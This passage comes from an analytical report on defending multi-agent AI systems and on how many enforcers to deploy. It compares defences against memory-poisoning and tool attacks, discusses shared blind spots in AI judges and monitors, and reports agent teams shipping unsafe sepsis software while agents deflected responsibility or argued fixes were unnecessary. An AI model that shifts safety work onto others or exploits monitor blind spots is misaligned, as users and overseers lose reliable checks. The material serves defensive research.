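Yan, Zhang and colleagues tested PropGuard, INFA-Guard and G-Safeguard on the same tasks. The table shows attack success and then the share of tasks the group got right by majority, for random networks running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Commonsense questions | Tool attacks | Poisoned memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% / 55% | 48% / 52% | 46% / 53% |
| G-Safeguard (cuts links) | 27% / 75% | 25% / 77% | 18% / 80% |
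| INFA-Guard (replaces and cleans) | 29% / 72% | 18% / 85% | 12% / 87% |
| PropGuard (repairs and replays) | 18% / 83% | 7% / 97% | 8% / 93% |

INFA-Guard let 18% of tool attacks through in this test but only 2% in its designers' own test. One possible reason is that INFA-Guard is meant to act between rounds, while this test measured the defences after three rounds of spread.

Xu and colleagues' comparison covers different methods and measures correct answers.

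| Condition | Commonsense questions | School mathematics | Questions needing several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.9% | 82.8% | 62.1% |
| Attack, no defence | 16.1% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| BlindGuard (cuts links) | 73.5% | 58.1% | 33.2% |
| G-Safeguard (cuts links) | 78.9% | 63.9% | 35.5% |
| AcMAS (steers activations) | 98.6% | 81.3% | 61.9% |

Neither table isolates the effect of repair, because the methods also differ in how well they detect compromised agents. G-Safeguard, for instance, wrongly flagged at least a fifth of healthy agents in Xu and colleagues' tests. Xu and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which they kept their own detector but isolated agents instead of steering them. With isolation, the share of multi-step tasks that the group finished fell from 98% to 68%. A task counted as finished if the group produced any answer, right or wrong.

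Yan, Zhang and colleagues similarly replaced repair with link-cutting, and the share of correct group answers fell from 83% to 77% on commonsense questions, from 97% to 87% for tool attacks and from 93% to 85% for poisoned memories. The percentages are consistent with 60 tasks per test, in which case each gap would be only four to six tasks and could be due to chance. Across all three tests, the totals would be 164 correct answers out of 180 with repair and 149 with link-cutting, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

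Removing an agent caused the largest loss where agents had separate jobs. The multi-step questions used five specialists, each doing one stage of the work. In the other study, all the agents attempted the same question, so removing one mostly meant the group had one fewer vote. An owner with several interchangeable agents therefore loses little by cutting one off.

These studies do not show whether steering works better than tracing and replaying, because no test here includes both AcMAS and PropGuard. None includes both BlindGuard and INFA-Guard either. G-Safeguard appears in all four studies, but its results vary too much to be a basis for comparing the other methods. It reduced the success of memory attacks by 53% in Zhou and colleagues' study, 60% in Yan, Zhang and colleagues', about 72% in Miao and colleagues' random networks and 93% in Xu and colleagues'. The designers of each new method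 also ran the tests themselves.

Repair is often impossible for agents that belong to someone else, but an owner can stop forwarding their messages at any time.

Research on repair is also scarce. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026), a survey of sources up to July 2026, sorted 452 safeguards for AI agents by purpose. Only 14 were "corrective" measures, a category that includes cleaning memories and replacing agents, and only 2 were recovery measures, which the survey defines as logging, revoking access and other responses after an incident. The rest aimed to prevent attacks (247), detect them (141) or contain the damage (48). The two people who sorted the safeguards initially agreed on the type only 69% of the time, so the smallest counts are approximate, but the imbalance is too large for labelling disagreements to explain.

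### Giving agents a false memory

An owner can also prepare agents before an attack. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. An attacker sent one agent a request that would wreck the laboratory if the agents followed it, and the agents could pass the request on in their own words.

One defence was a "vaccine", a false memory placed at the start of an agent's history. In this memory, the agent had refused a harmful request on an unrelated matter. An active version also had the agent warn other agents, so every worker was also an enforcer. Peigné and colleagues compared the vaccines with two kinds of written safety instructions. One told agents to be wary, and the other also told them to act against the spread.

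They then tested whether the defences made agents too suspicious, by sending them strange but harmless requests. The results are averages over five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, with 36 laboratory runs per model for each defence.

| Defence | Laboratory survived | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
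| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The active vaccine protected the laboratory about as well as the instructions did, since a gap of two or three points is within the margin of error. Its advantage was that agents stayed cooperative. On average, only the instructions made them less so, although Peigné and colleagues describe a trade-off between security and cooperation. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o accepted 92% of harmless requests without a defence and 17% with active instructions.

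The results behind these averages varied widely between models. With GPT-4o mini, the laboratory survived half the time with or without the passive vaccine, but 86% of the time with the active one. With GPT-3.5, explosions were more common with either kind of instruction or the active vaccine than with no defence, though with 36 runs per condition this could be due to chance. These models are now old, and newer ones may react differently. Accepting odd requests is also only a rough measure of cooperation, because a group could accept them all and still work badly together.

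### One reply or a lasting change

The reformed drone stayed compliant without further help, but most repairs to language-model agents are less permanent. Steering changes the agent's current reply but leaves the false note about Tolkien in its memory, so the system will have to correct the agent again the next time it reads the note. Steering also cannot supply a missing fact, so the right birthplace must come from the model's own knowledge or from another document.

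INFA-Guard similarly changes only the replies of infected agents. Zhou and colleagues expect these agents to recover as healthy messages come to make up most of what they read, so their recovery depends on their neighbours. PropGuard's repair can last longer, because a cleaned memory stays clean until someone poisons it again, but the repaired agent is as easy to mislead as before. Cutting an agent's links does not change the agent, so it could resume the harm as soon as someone reconnected it.

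A vaccine comes closer to changing an agent's disposition, since one false memory about an unrelated request affected how agents handled a new request. But the vaccine is still text in the agent's history, and it may stop working if that text is no longer in the agent's context. Researchers could test whether a repair lasts by switching off the defence and attacking the same agents again.

None of these defences retrains the model. This matters most for agents like those Ye and Steinhardt trained on bad advice, because they have no false note to delete. Steering might suppress the fault one reply at a time. Replacing the agent, as INFA-Guard does, would remove the fault if the healthy agent ran on a different model, but only the original agent's place in the network would remain.

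## What happens to detection and cost as enforcers are added

An enforcer has to catch an offender before it can fine, repair or remove it, and a larger team ought to catch more. The simplest model assumes that enforcers work independently. Each notices a given violation with probability *p* in any one step, and whether one notices it makes no difference to the others. All *k* enforcers then miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

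chance that at least one catches it = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

An extra enforcer matters only when all the others miss, so the *k*th enforcer adds *p*(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹ to the chance of a catch in one step. If the violation continues until an enforcer catches it, the average wait in steps is 1 divided by the total chance of a catch in one step. The table gives the results when each enforcer has a 10% chance of catching the violation in each step.

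| Enforcers | Chance of a catch in one step | Added by the last enforcer | Average steps until a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 points | 10 |
| 2 | 19% | 9 points | 5.3 |
| 4 | 34% | 7.3 points | 2.9 |
| 8 | 57% | 4.8 points | 1.8 |

The second enforcer shortens the average wait by almost five steps. Going from four enforcers to eight shortens it by only about one.

In this model, adding an enforcer never reduces detection, but it can reduce net benefit. Suppose a warehouse agent enters one false count per step, catching it is worth 100 credits, and each enforcer costs 4 credits per step. The ninth enforcer raises the chance of a catch by 4.3 percentage points, which is worth 4.3 credits. The tenth adds 3.9 credits, which is less than it costs, so net benefit is highest with nine enforcers.

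Nine enforcers still miss 39% of false counts in the step when they occur. The owner could catch more, but each additional catch would cost more than 100 credits. Having one enforcer too many or too few makes little difference, because the net benefit is 25.3 credits a step with nine enforcers and at least 24.9 with eight or ten. The net benefit stays positive until the 23rd enforcer is added.

The best number of enforcers also depends on how likely each one is to notice a false count. With the same value and cost, it is five if each has a 5% chance, nine at 10%, six at 30% and four at 50%. Below 4%, even the first enforcer loses money. The best number rises and then falls because poor enforcers soon stop being worth their cost, while a few good ones leave little for others to find.

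### When enforcers miss the same things

Enforcers that share a blind spot do not make independent errors. For example, two enforcers that run on similar language models may accept the same misleading advertisement. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this problem by having nine language models label 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If those items had been violations, nine enforcers running on these models would have missed all 51.

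A standard formula converts *k* judges with correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *ρ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here *ρ* was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. The formula can never give more than 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6, however many judges with the same correlation an owner adds. The effective number describes how reliable the judges' combined vote is, so it cannot simply replace *k* in the detection formula, but it is a warning against counting copies as extra enforcers.

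Mixing models only partly reduces the errors that judges share. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The errors of two judges that differed only in their random training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Changing the model family or the prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

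Returns can also diminish because an owner sends the first enforcers where they will catch the most offenders. *Reducing Cartel Violence* (2025) assumes this in its model of Mexican drug cartels. The police spread their effort across cities to take as many cartel members as possible out of action, so each increase in effort goes to places where it removes fewer members.

*Cooperative Patrol Routing* (2025) varied the number of simulated police patrols that learned routes through a city zone. Two patrols achieved results fairly similar to those of larger teams, so results per patrol were best with two. But a third or fourth patrol would be more useful in practice than the simulation suggests, because real patrols sometimes leave their routes to attend an accident or take an offender to the police station, and the simulated patrols never did.

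### A phone network with its own police

In *Evaluating the Cost of Enforcement by Agent-based Simulation*, Balke, De Vos and Padget (2013) looked for the point at which the costs of enforcement exceed its benefits. They simulated 400 phone users who could save battery power by sharing downloads. Users who want the same file each download part of it over the mobile network and pass that part on over a short-range link, which uses about 4% as much energy per bit as the mobile network.

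Suppose that downloading a file takes 100 units of energy and two phones split the download. Each phone uses 50 units to download its half, about 2 to send it, and a little to receive the other half. A phone that free-rides by keeping its half to itself saves about 2 units, but its partner must use another 50 to download the missing half.

Users compare this gain with the likely fine. Enforcers are extra phones that have no files of their own to fetch. When an enforcer is free, it accepts any request to share, always sends its part and reports partners that don't send theirs. The provider then punishes the offender by sending it messages that drain its battery. It punishes each violation only once, however many enforcers saw it.

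Balke and colleagues set the number of enforcers at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5% of the number of users, or up to 20 enforcers. They also tried ten fines, from one to ten times the gain from free-riding. They ran each combination 50 times, and each user had 50 files to fetch per run. They measured the energy everyone used, including the enforcers, as a ratio to the energy needed if every user downloaded every file alone. This ratio left out the energy offenders lost to fines.

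The ratio was about 0.78 without enforcers. It was lower with enforcers at every fine level, and it kept falling until they made up 3% of users. It rose again at 4% and 5%, but stayed lower than without enforcers. The 12 enforcers at 3% therefore saved more energy than the 20 at 5%.

Balke and colleagues state that 5% enforcers detect more violations than 3%. Energy use still rose, because the enforcers themselves used energy and the extra detections did not save enough to offset this. An owner who looked only at the number of offenders caught would have missed the rise in energy use and kept adding enforcers.

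False positives contributed almost nothing to the reversal. Enforcers sometimes reported honest users who had moved out of range before sending their part, but this happened to only about 7 users in 100,000.

Enforcement had a financial cost as well as an energy cost. Balke and colleagues assumed that enforcers would receive free phone service, worth about €15 a month each, in return for their work. If 3% of one large provider's 35 million customers were enforcers, the provider would lose nearly €16 million a month in revenue. The best number of enforcers for the provider could therefore be well below the number that saves the most energy.

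### Why energy use rose again

Balke and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. With more enforcers, several may observe the same violation, but only one observation leads to a fine. Successful enforcement also leads users to share, so fewer violations are left to catch. In both cases, the enforcers still use battery power.

The overlap explanation is weak, because Balke and colleagues also report that two enforcers saw the same interaction only a very few times. Results from an earlier version of the simulation also count against it. *Towards the Governance of Open Distributed Systems* (Balke, 2011) gives counts for 200 users, half of them self-interested, a quarter always honest and a quarter malicious.

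| | 2 enforcers (1%) | 10 enforcers (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 3,935 | 4,500 |
| Violations punished | 533 | 1,074 |
| Share of violations punished | 14% | 24% |
| Violations punished per enforcer | 267 | 107 |

Ten enforcers caught 24% of violations, whereas the result for two predicts about 52% if enforcers are independent. Duplicate observations can explain only a little of this shortfall. If ten independent enforcers caught 24% between them, only about a tenth of their observations would be duplicates, but catches per enforcer fell by 60%. The counts come from a single combination of settings and are not enough to identify what else made the larger team less productive.

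The enforcers probably didn't run out of violations to catch either, since violations rose by 14%. The fine was probably too small for the larger team to deter more users. In these runs, it was three times the gain from free-riding, so a user caught 14% of the time would lose 0.4 times its gain on average, and one caught 24% of the time would lose 0.7 times its gain. Free-riding was still profitable on average in both cases. The enforcers would have had to catch more than a third of violations to make it unprofitable, although some users may have stopped sooner, since each judged the risk from its own record of fines.

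Rising compliance is more plausible in the 2013 study, where fines went up to ten times the gain. At that level, catching 14% of violations is enough to make free-riding unprofitable, so additional enforcers have few violations left to deter. Balke and colleagues found that raising fines helped less as they grew, and that very high fines could increase energy use because enforcers used battery power without finding violations.

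The energy each enforcer uses explains the reversal at every fine level. An enforcer downloads and sends its part of a file whether or not anyone cheats, much as the monitoring cost in Fagundes and colleagues' traffic model applies even when nobody offends. Catching a cheat also saves no energy by itself, because by the time the enforcer reports a user, the partners have already missed their part of the file and must download it again. The system benefits only if the fine makes somebody share next time. Extra detections that change nobody's behaviour therefore waste energy in this network, whereas in the warehouse a catch might stop a bad order before it ships.

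### Police, direct trust and reputation

In their companion study, Balke and colleagues compared police agents with two arrangements that need no specialised enforcers. Under direct trust, a user never again shares with anyone who has cheated it. Under reputation, a user also asks its neighbours about any possible partner it does not know. The 23,400 runs covered networks of 200, 400 and 800 users, with different mixtures of honest, self-interested and malicious users.

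A small number of police saved the most energy, and direct trust also saved some. Reputation used more energy than no enforcement. One reason is that asking and answering questions about other users drained batteries. This was especially wasteful in populations where most users would have shared anyway. Malicious users also gave everyone else a bad report, and others believed reports from sources they did not yet know. Self-interested users never answered questions because answering used energy, which made them second-order free-riders.

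The ranking depends partly on how often users meet. Reputation did worse in larger networks, where two users were less likely to meet again soon and information about any one user was less useful. If the same five agents worked together in a warehouse every day, each would learn whom to trust much faster and with fewer messages.

The companion study also found a limit to the useful number of police. Networks with 5% police used significantly more energy than those with 1, 2 or 3%, but had only slightly fewer violations, and that difference was not significant. This is another reason to doubt that rising compliance caused the reversal.

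The police could fine malicious users but not exclude them, so additional police could record more of their violations without preventing any. Direct trust can at least stop a malicious user from exploiting the same victim twice. Balke's thesis suggests combining direct trust with a smaller police force. The combination might deter self-interested users and gradually shut out malicious ones, but neither study tested it.

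### Comparing the drone patrol with the baseline

The phone enforcers added less than they would have if they had worked independently, while those in Tamang and Bora's drone patrol added more. According to the log, a single enforcer reformed the malicious drone in 13% of runs. Two enforcers reformed it in 63%. Two independent enforcers, each as effective as the single one, would be expected to reform it in 25% of runs (1 − 0.867²), or in 36% if the single-enforcer rate is the published 20%.

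Chance is one possible explanation. For two independent enforcers to reach 63%, each would need a 39% success rate, or about 12 reforms in 30 runs, but the single enforcer made four. A less extreme possibility is that the true rates are about 29% for one enforcer and 50% for two, and that by chance the single enforcer did worse than its true rate and the pair did better. Assuming independence, an approximate statistical test puts the chance of a discrepancy at least this large at about 1% if the log is correct and about 7% if the published figure is.

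Longer runs could also raise the reform rate by giving enforcers more time to search, though only the time before a reform counts. To explain the whole gap, patrols with two enforcers would have needed about three and a half times as much searching time as patrols with one. In Tamang and Bora's log, patrols that never reformed the drone lasted 160 steps on average with two enforcers and 139 with one. These averages are an imperfect guide to searching time, since a short run is more likely to end without a reform, but they make such a large difference unlikely.

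Cooperation would be a more interesting explanation, but even perfect coordination might not account for the 63%. If one enforcer covered the places the other had left, the pair could find more than two that wandered at random. Tamang and Bora mention messages between enforcers only as future work, so any cooperation would have to come from how the enforcers moved. Two enforcers that never searched the same place at the same time would still have only twice the coverage of one, and doubling the log's 13% gives 27%, far below 63%.

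None of these explanations is convincing alone. The simplest account is that the single enforcer had bad luck and the pair searched for slightly longer, but an unreported difference between the two batches of runs could also explain the result. Several hundred more runs with one enforcer would show whether its true reform rate is closer to 13% or 39%. Until then, the patrol is weak evidence that enforcers generally do better together than the independence formula predicts.

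### When too few enforcers let violations spread

The baseline assumes that the number of offenders does not affect anyone's chance of being caught. If an enforcer can deal with only one offender at a time, each additional offender makes offending safer for others. Order can then depend on having a minimum number of enforcers.

Epstein (2002), in *Modeling civil violence*, simulated this process with citizens and police officers who move around a grid of 40 by 40 squares. Each citizen has a level of hardship, *H*, and a dislike of risk, *R*, both drawn at random between 0 and 1. All citizens give the government the same legitimacy, *L*. A citizen's grievance is *H* × (1 − *L*), and the citizen estimates the chance of arrest as

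*P* = 1 − exp(−2.3 × *C*/*A*),

where *C* is the number of officers in view and *A* is the number of rebels in view, including the citizen. The citizen rebels if

grievance − *R* × *P* > 0.1.

In each turn, an officer arrests one randomly chosen rebel within view.

For example, a citizen with a hardship of 0.9 under a government with a legitimacy of 0.8 has a grievance of 0.18. If the citizen's risk aversion is 0.2, they stay quiet when one officer is in view and no one else is rebelling, because the estimated chance of arrest is 90%. Once four others are rebelling, the estimate falls to 37% and the citizen joins them. With two officers in view, the citizen joins only once nine others are rebelling. Each person who joins makes others more willing to join, so a small group can start a large outbreak if too few officers are nearby.

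*Modeling Civil Violence* (Epstein, Steinbruner and Parker, 2001), a fuller working paper on the same model, started with officers on 7.4% of the squares and gradually withdrew them. At some point, one more small cut set off a rebellion. When legitimacy instead fell gradually from 0.9 to 0.2, officers arrested the angriest citizens one by one as they rebelled, and no large outbreak followed. A sudden fall from 0.9 to 0.7 did cause an outbreak, because many citizens rebelled at once.

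An extra enforcer can make a very large difference near such a threshold but may do almost nothing well above it. An owner who removes enforcers one at a time could therefore see few violations after each cut and conclude that the next is safe too, even though the level of violations would be a poor guide to how close the system was to the threshold.

*Nonlinear Dynamics of Crime and Violence in Urban Settings* (Fonoberova, Fonoberov and colleagues, 2012) adapted Epstein's model to cities and estimated a threshold of 2.3 officers per 1,000 citizens under one group of settings. Violence was very low above that threshold and increased sharply as the number of officers fell from 2.3 to 1.9 per 1,000. It then levelled off because so many offenders were in jail, and rose again below 1.4.

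Larger simulated cities needed more officers per person. To keep active offenders below 0.2% of the population each day, a city of 63,000 needed about 1.5 officers per 1,000 people, and one of 2.3 million needed about 2.0. Officers in the larger city gathered around one outbreak and left other areas exposed to further outbreaks. A large network of software agents could have a similar problem if its enforcers all rushed to the same incident.

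Fonoberova and colleagues compared this result with FBI data on 5,660 American cities. At six violent crimes per 1,000 people, cities of 10,000 typically had 2.4 officers per 1,000 people and cities of a million had 3.7. This pattern fits the model but does not confirm the model's explanation, since cities also hire officers in response to crime and for many other reasons. In the model, outbreaks also depended on how citizens judged risk. In its main versions, citizens largely ignored the police until there was about one officer for every four offenders in view. Large outbreaks did not occur when perceived risk rose steeply with the first officer. Whether artificial agents have a threshold would similarly depend on how they respond to seeing others break a norm.

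A second version of Epstein's model replaces the rebellion with killing between two ethnic groups, and the officers act as peacekeepers. Epstein and colleagues measured the time until one group had wiped out the other, with 50 runs for each size of force. Larger forces delayed this outcome on average, but some delayed it less than slightly smaller ones did.

Those dips may be noise. With peacekeepers on 8% of the squares, some runs were still going at 15,000 cycles while others ended within tens of cycles, so even an average over 50 runs can vary widely by chance. Epstein and colleagues infer diminishing returns above a certain force size, mainly because the spread of the times levelled off, but the average time rose roughly in a straight line. They stopped every run at 15,000 cycles, so the averages understate how long the most successful forces could have kept both groups alive.

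## How several enforcers share the work

The independence formula for detection assumes that an enforcer works as hard in a team of ten as it would alone. But an enforcer whose own payoff falls when it punishes may be tempted to leave the punishing to others, which is called second-order free-riding. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game of this kind, in which one volunteer is enough to help everybody and each player would rather someone else volunteered.

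### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose that *n* agents see the same false count and that one punisher is enough to stop the offender. Each agent values the punishment at *b* credits, whoever carries it out, and punishing costs *c* credits, which is less than *b*. A lone agent always punishes, because it comes out *b* − *c* ahead. Two or more agents with no way of agreeing on a punisher have to guess what the others will do. In the symmetric equilibrium, they all punish with the same probability *p*, which follows from four steps:

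1. An agent that punishes gets *b* − *c* for certain.
2. An agent that holds back gets *b* unless the other *n* − 1 agents all hold back too. Its average payoff is *b* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹).
3. An agent chooses at random only if both options are equally good. Setting the two payoffs equal gives (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*.
4. Each agent therefore holds back with probability (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)), and all *n* hold back with probability (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

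The table gives the results when punishing costs 1 credit and is worth 5 to each agent, so that *c*/*b* is 0.2.

| Possible punishers | Chance that a given agent punishes | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

Each additional agent raises the share of violations that go unpunished, which approaches 20% as the group grows. If five agents each still punished 80% of the time, as they would in a pair, they would miss only about 3 violations in 10,000. Larger groups don't save effort either, since an average of 1.6 or 1.7 agents punish each violation in groups of two to ten. The effort is more uneven in the larger groups, where several agents punish some violations and none punish others.

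Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, tested the model on 252 students. A thief could take 50 units from each of two or five victims, and any victim could pay 25 to recover everyone's money. The model predicts that each victim will act 50% of the time in pairs and 16% in groups of five, so the thief should lose the money in 75% of cases with two victims and 58% with five. Students did act less often in the larger groups. This doesn't show that more thieves got away, because five victims who each acted 30% of the time would still stop 83% of thefts. Experiments on the dilemma have generally not shown the predicted rise in cases where nobody acts.

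The problem largely disappeared when acting cost one victim less than the others (25 units rather than 35). Groups then left the job to that victim without discussing it. The lower-cost victims at first acted less often in larger groups, but with practice they acted at equally high rates in larger and smaller groups.

*Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) reports an earlier experiment with groups of three victims. When all three had the same cost of punishing, they punished 73% of thefts, and exactly one victim paid to punish in 50% of cases. When one victim could punish more cheaply, these figures rose to 81% and 66%. Once punished thieves also had to pay a penalty, theft was less common in groups with unequal costs (21%) than in those with equal costs (39%).

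The punishers in both experiments were victims recovering their own money. An outside enforcer faces the same dilemma only if it gains when a colleague punishes, for example because the owner pays the whole team for each offender stopped. In one version of the 2015 experiment, punishing cost more than the victim recovered, which is closer to an outsider's position. Even then, victims punished 44% of thefts when their costs were equal and 60% when one had a lower cost. An owner of artificial enforcers can get the same benefit more simply by assigning each shelf to one enforcer.

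### When outsiders punish too much

Because many people punish even when they gain nothing by it, adding outsiders can produce too much punishment. *Group Size Effect and Over-Punishment in the Case of Third Party Enforcement* (Kamei, 2018) varied the number of outsiders in the prisoner's dilemma that Fehr and Fischbacher had used with one outsider. Two cooperating players earned 45 points each, and a player who defected against a cooperator earned 55. Each outsider had 40 points and could spend up to 20 on punishing each player, and each point spent took three from the target. The same 144 students made decisions for all four group sizes, both as players and as outsiders.

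| Outsiders | Players who cooperated | Points each outsider spent on a defector with a cooperating partner | Total taken from that defector | Points left to each of two cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 4.1 | 12 | 41.9 |
| 2 | 53% | 3.1 | 18 | 38.9 |
| 4 | 65% | 3.6 | 43 | 35.3 |
| 10 | 71% | 2.7 | 82 | 22.3 |

In the largest group, ten outsiders each spent about a third less than a lone outsider did, but together they took more than six times as much from a defector. Defecting was slightly profitable with one outsider. With two, it was profitable only if the partner also defected, and with four or more it was never profitable.

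Ten outsiders overshot by a wide margin. Defecting gained a player 10 points, so 4 points of punishment between them would have been enough to cancel the gain. They spent 27, enough to take 82 points from a player who had only 55. (Kamei set negative earnings to zero.)

Roughly a fifth of outsiders punished players even when both had cooperated. Average spending per outsider on this punishment changed little with group size, so the damage grew with the number of outsiders. With ten outsiders, two cooperators kept 22.3 points each, less than the 25 they would have had if both had defected and nobody had punished them. Cooperation rose with every increase in the number of outsiders, but cooperators' earnings fell. Of the sizes tested, four was the smallest that made cooperation the better choice whatever the partner did. Adding six more outsiders increased deterrence but mostly just lowered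 people's earnings.

Kamei ran a second experiment to find out why outsiders in large groups reduced their punishment so little. Another 48 students guessed how much the other nine outsiders would spend on punishment, and their own spending rose almost one for one with their guesses. In the volunteer's dilemma, an agent punishes less when it expects others to punish, but these students punished more, perhaps because they disliked paying less than their fair share. Kamei acknowledges another possibility, that people who enjoy punishing assume others enjoy it too.

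In a third experiment, groups of ten outsiders voted on how many points each of them would spend on punishment, and the median vote applied to everyone. All four groups voted not to punish cooperators. For a defector whose partner had cooperated, three groups chose 1 or 2 points each and the fourth chose 5. Even 1 point each takes 30 points from the defector, three times the gain from defecting, so voting stopped the punishment of cooperators but only reduced the excessive punishment of defectors.

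Joint decisions can also reduce punishment too much. Kamei (2017), in *Altruistic Norm Enforcement and Decision-Making Format in a Dilemma*, found that two outsiders who chose one punishment together punished too weakly to deter defection, whereas two who decided separately could punish enough to deter it. Two enforcers that issue one joint penalty may therefore deter no better than one. The owner of a software system can avoid penalties that are too harsh or too weak by setting the penalty for each violation in advance, however many enforcers report it, as the provider did in Balke and colleagues' phone network.

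### Waiting until enough others will join

Sometimes one punisher is not enough, and an agent that punishes alone loses more than it gains. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, modelled groups of 18 in which agents willing to punish first signal this to the others, at a small loss to themselves. If enough others signal too, they punish anyone who does not cooperate. Otherwise they don't punish, and lose nothing more.

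The cost to each punisher is *k*/*m*ᵃ, where *m* is the number of punishers and *a* is 2 in the main version. If a lone punisher would pay 16 credits, two would pay 4 each and four would pay 1 each, so the total falls from 16 credits to 8 and then to 4. The rationale is that an offender can fight back against one punisher but hardly against four.

Suppose the group needs four punishers. With three, nobody punishes and the signals are wasted. A fourth makes punishment possible, and because cooperation would collapse if any of the four withdrew, none is tempted to leave the work to the others. A fifth makes punishing less burdensome, but any one of them could then drop out without harm, so the temptation returns. Adding a punisher therefore brings a large gain at the threshold and much smaller gains beyond it.

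When cooperation produced twice the payoff that cooperators gave up, punishers could survive only if the required number of punishers was at least four. With a requirement of four out of 18, groups achieved about two-thirds of the gains from cooperation that were possible with higher requirements. Punishers had to be much more common to survive if *a* was 1, meaning that the total payoff lost to punishing was the same however many punishers shared the loss.

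An owner should check whether the assumption that punishment takes fewer resources in total when more agents join in applies to software. If the platform deducts the fine, ten enforcers use at least as many resources in total as one. The assumption fits better when several agents have to block an offender at the same time, or when the offender can retaliate. Signalling an intention to punish also has to use enough of an agent's resources to make bluffing unprofitable. Otherwise, an agent could promise to punish and then leave the work to others. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors* also assumes that only the punishers can organise. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) drops that assumption and reaches the opposite result.

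### Teams of language-model agents

Language-model agents can leave work to one another even when they save nothing by it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. They tested five Anthropic models and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

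One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. The danger was that a team with no malicious agents would still deliver unsafe software and nobody would stop it.

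With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with the other two. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview (3 points) and 12 to 17 points with the others.

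Another language model read the agents' logs to see where the checking broke down. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did. Some agents that noticed the problem said someone else should deal with it, or argued that it did not need fixing. These three steps statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the news task, where the share could be due to chance. Srinivasan and colleagues caution that they observed these behaviours without assigning them, so the figures do not prove what caused the gap.

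In the most direct test of adding enforcers, each coder had a separate reviewer who had to approve the work before the coder could finish. This did not reliably close the gap. Reviews by fellow coders or by the manager did no better, even when reviewers were told to test the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety also failed.

Other changes helped more. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

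| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document from the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was one of the existing eight coders, with responsibility for the whole system and authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, naming a lead achieved what extra reviewers had not. The gain varied by model, from 79 points with Mythos Preview to 38 with Opus 4.6 and none with Opus 4.1. On the news task, a lead made little difference without the document. Agents did not test more when they had the document, so it probably worked by making them more cautious in their own parts of the software.

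Srinivasan and colleagues also tested teams that wrote consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead made the team's proposals more ethical than the single agent's, and adding a safety document improved them further.

According to Srinivasan and colleagues, agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned tasks, which is often sensible because an agent that acts outside its instructions can do harm. Higher rewards for catching problems might therefore do little to change these agents' behavior, although they would help in the volunteer's dilemma. Making one agent responsible for catching problems can help in both cases. The evidence comes from one developer's models, and other developers' models may divide responsibility differently.

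### Enforcers with the same blind spots

Enforcers that run on the same model also tend to overlook the same problems. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, argue that supervising models can share the biases of the agents they watch because both are built in the same way. If supervisors also adjust their judgments to one another, they can all fail together. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the shared errors measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

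Enforcers that run on the same model share its blind spots, which limits how many violations they can catch together. Suppose that the model never recognises 20% of violations, and that each enforcer has a 50% chance of catching each remaining violation. One enforcer would catch 40% of all violations, two would catch 60% and eight would catch just under 80%. No number of copies could catch more than 80%. Three fully independent enforcers that each caught 40% would together catch 78%, about as many as the eight copies.

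If the owner instead ran four of the eight on a second model with unrelated blind spots, the team would catch 94%. In practice, models share some blind spots, so the gain would be smaller. Bisconti and colleagues recommend also varying what supervisors look at and giving them separate authority. In the warehouse, one enforcer could read the agents' messages while another weighed the shelves, because a message that fools every language model would not change the weight.

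### A reviewer who gets tired

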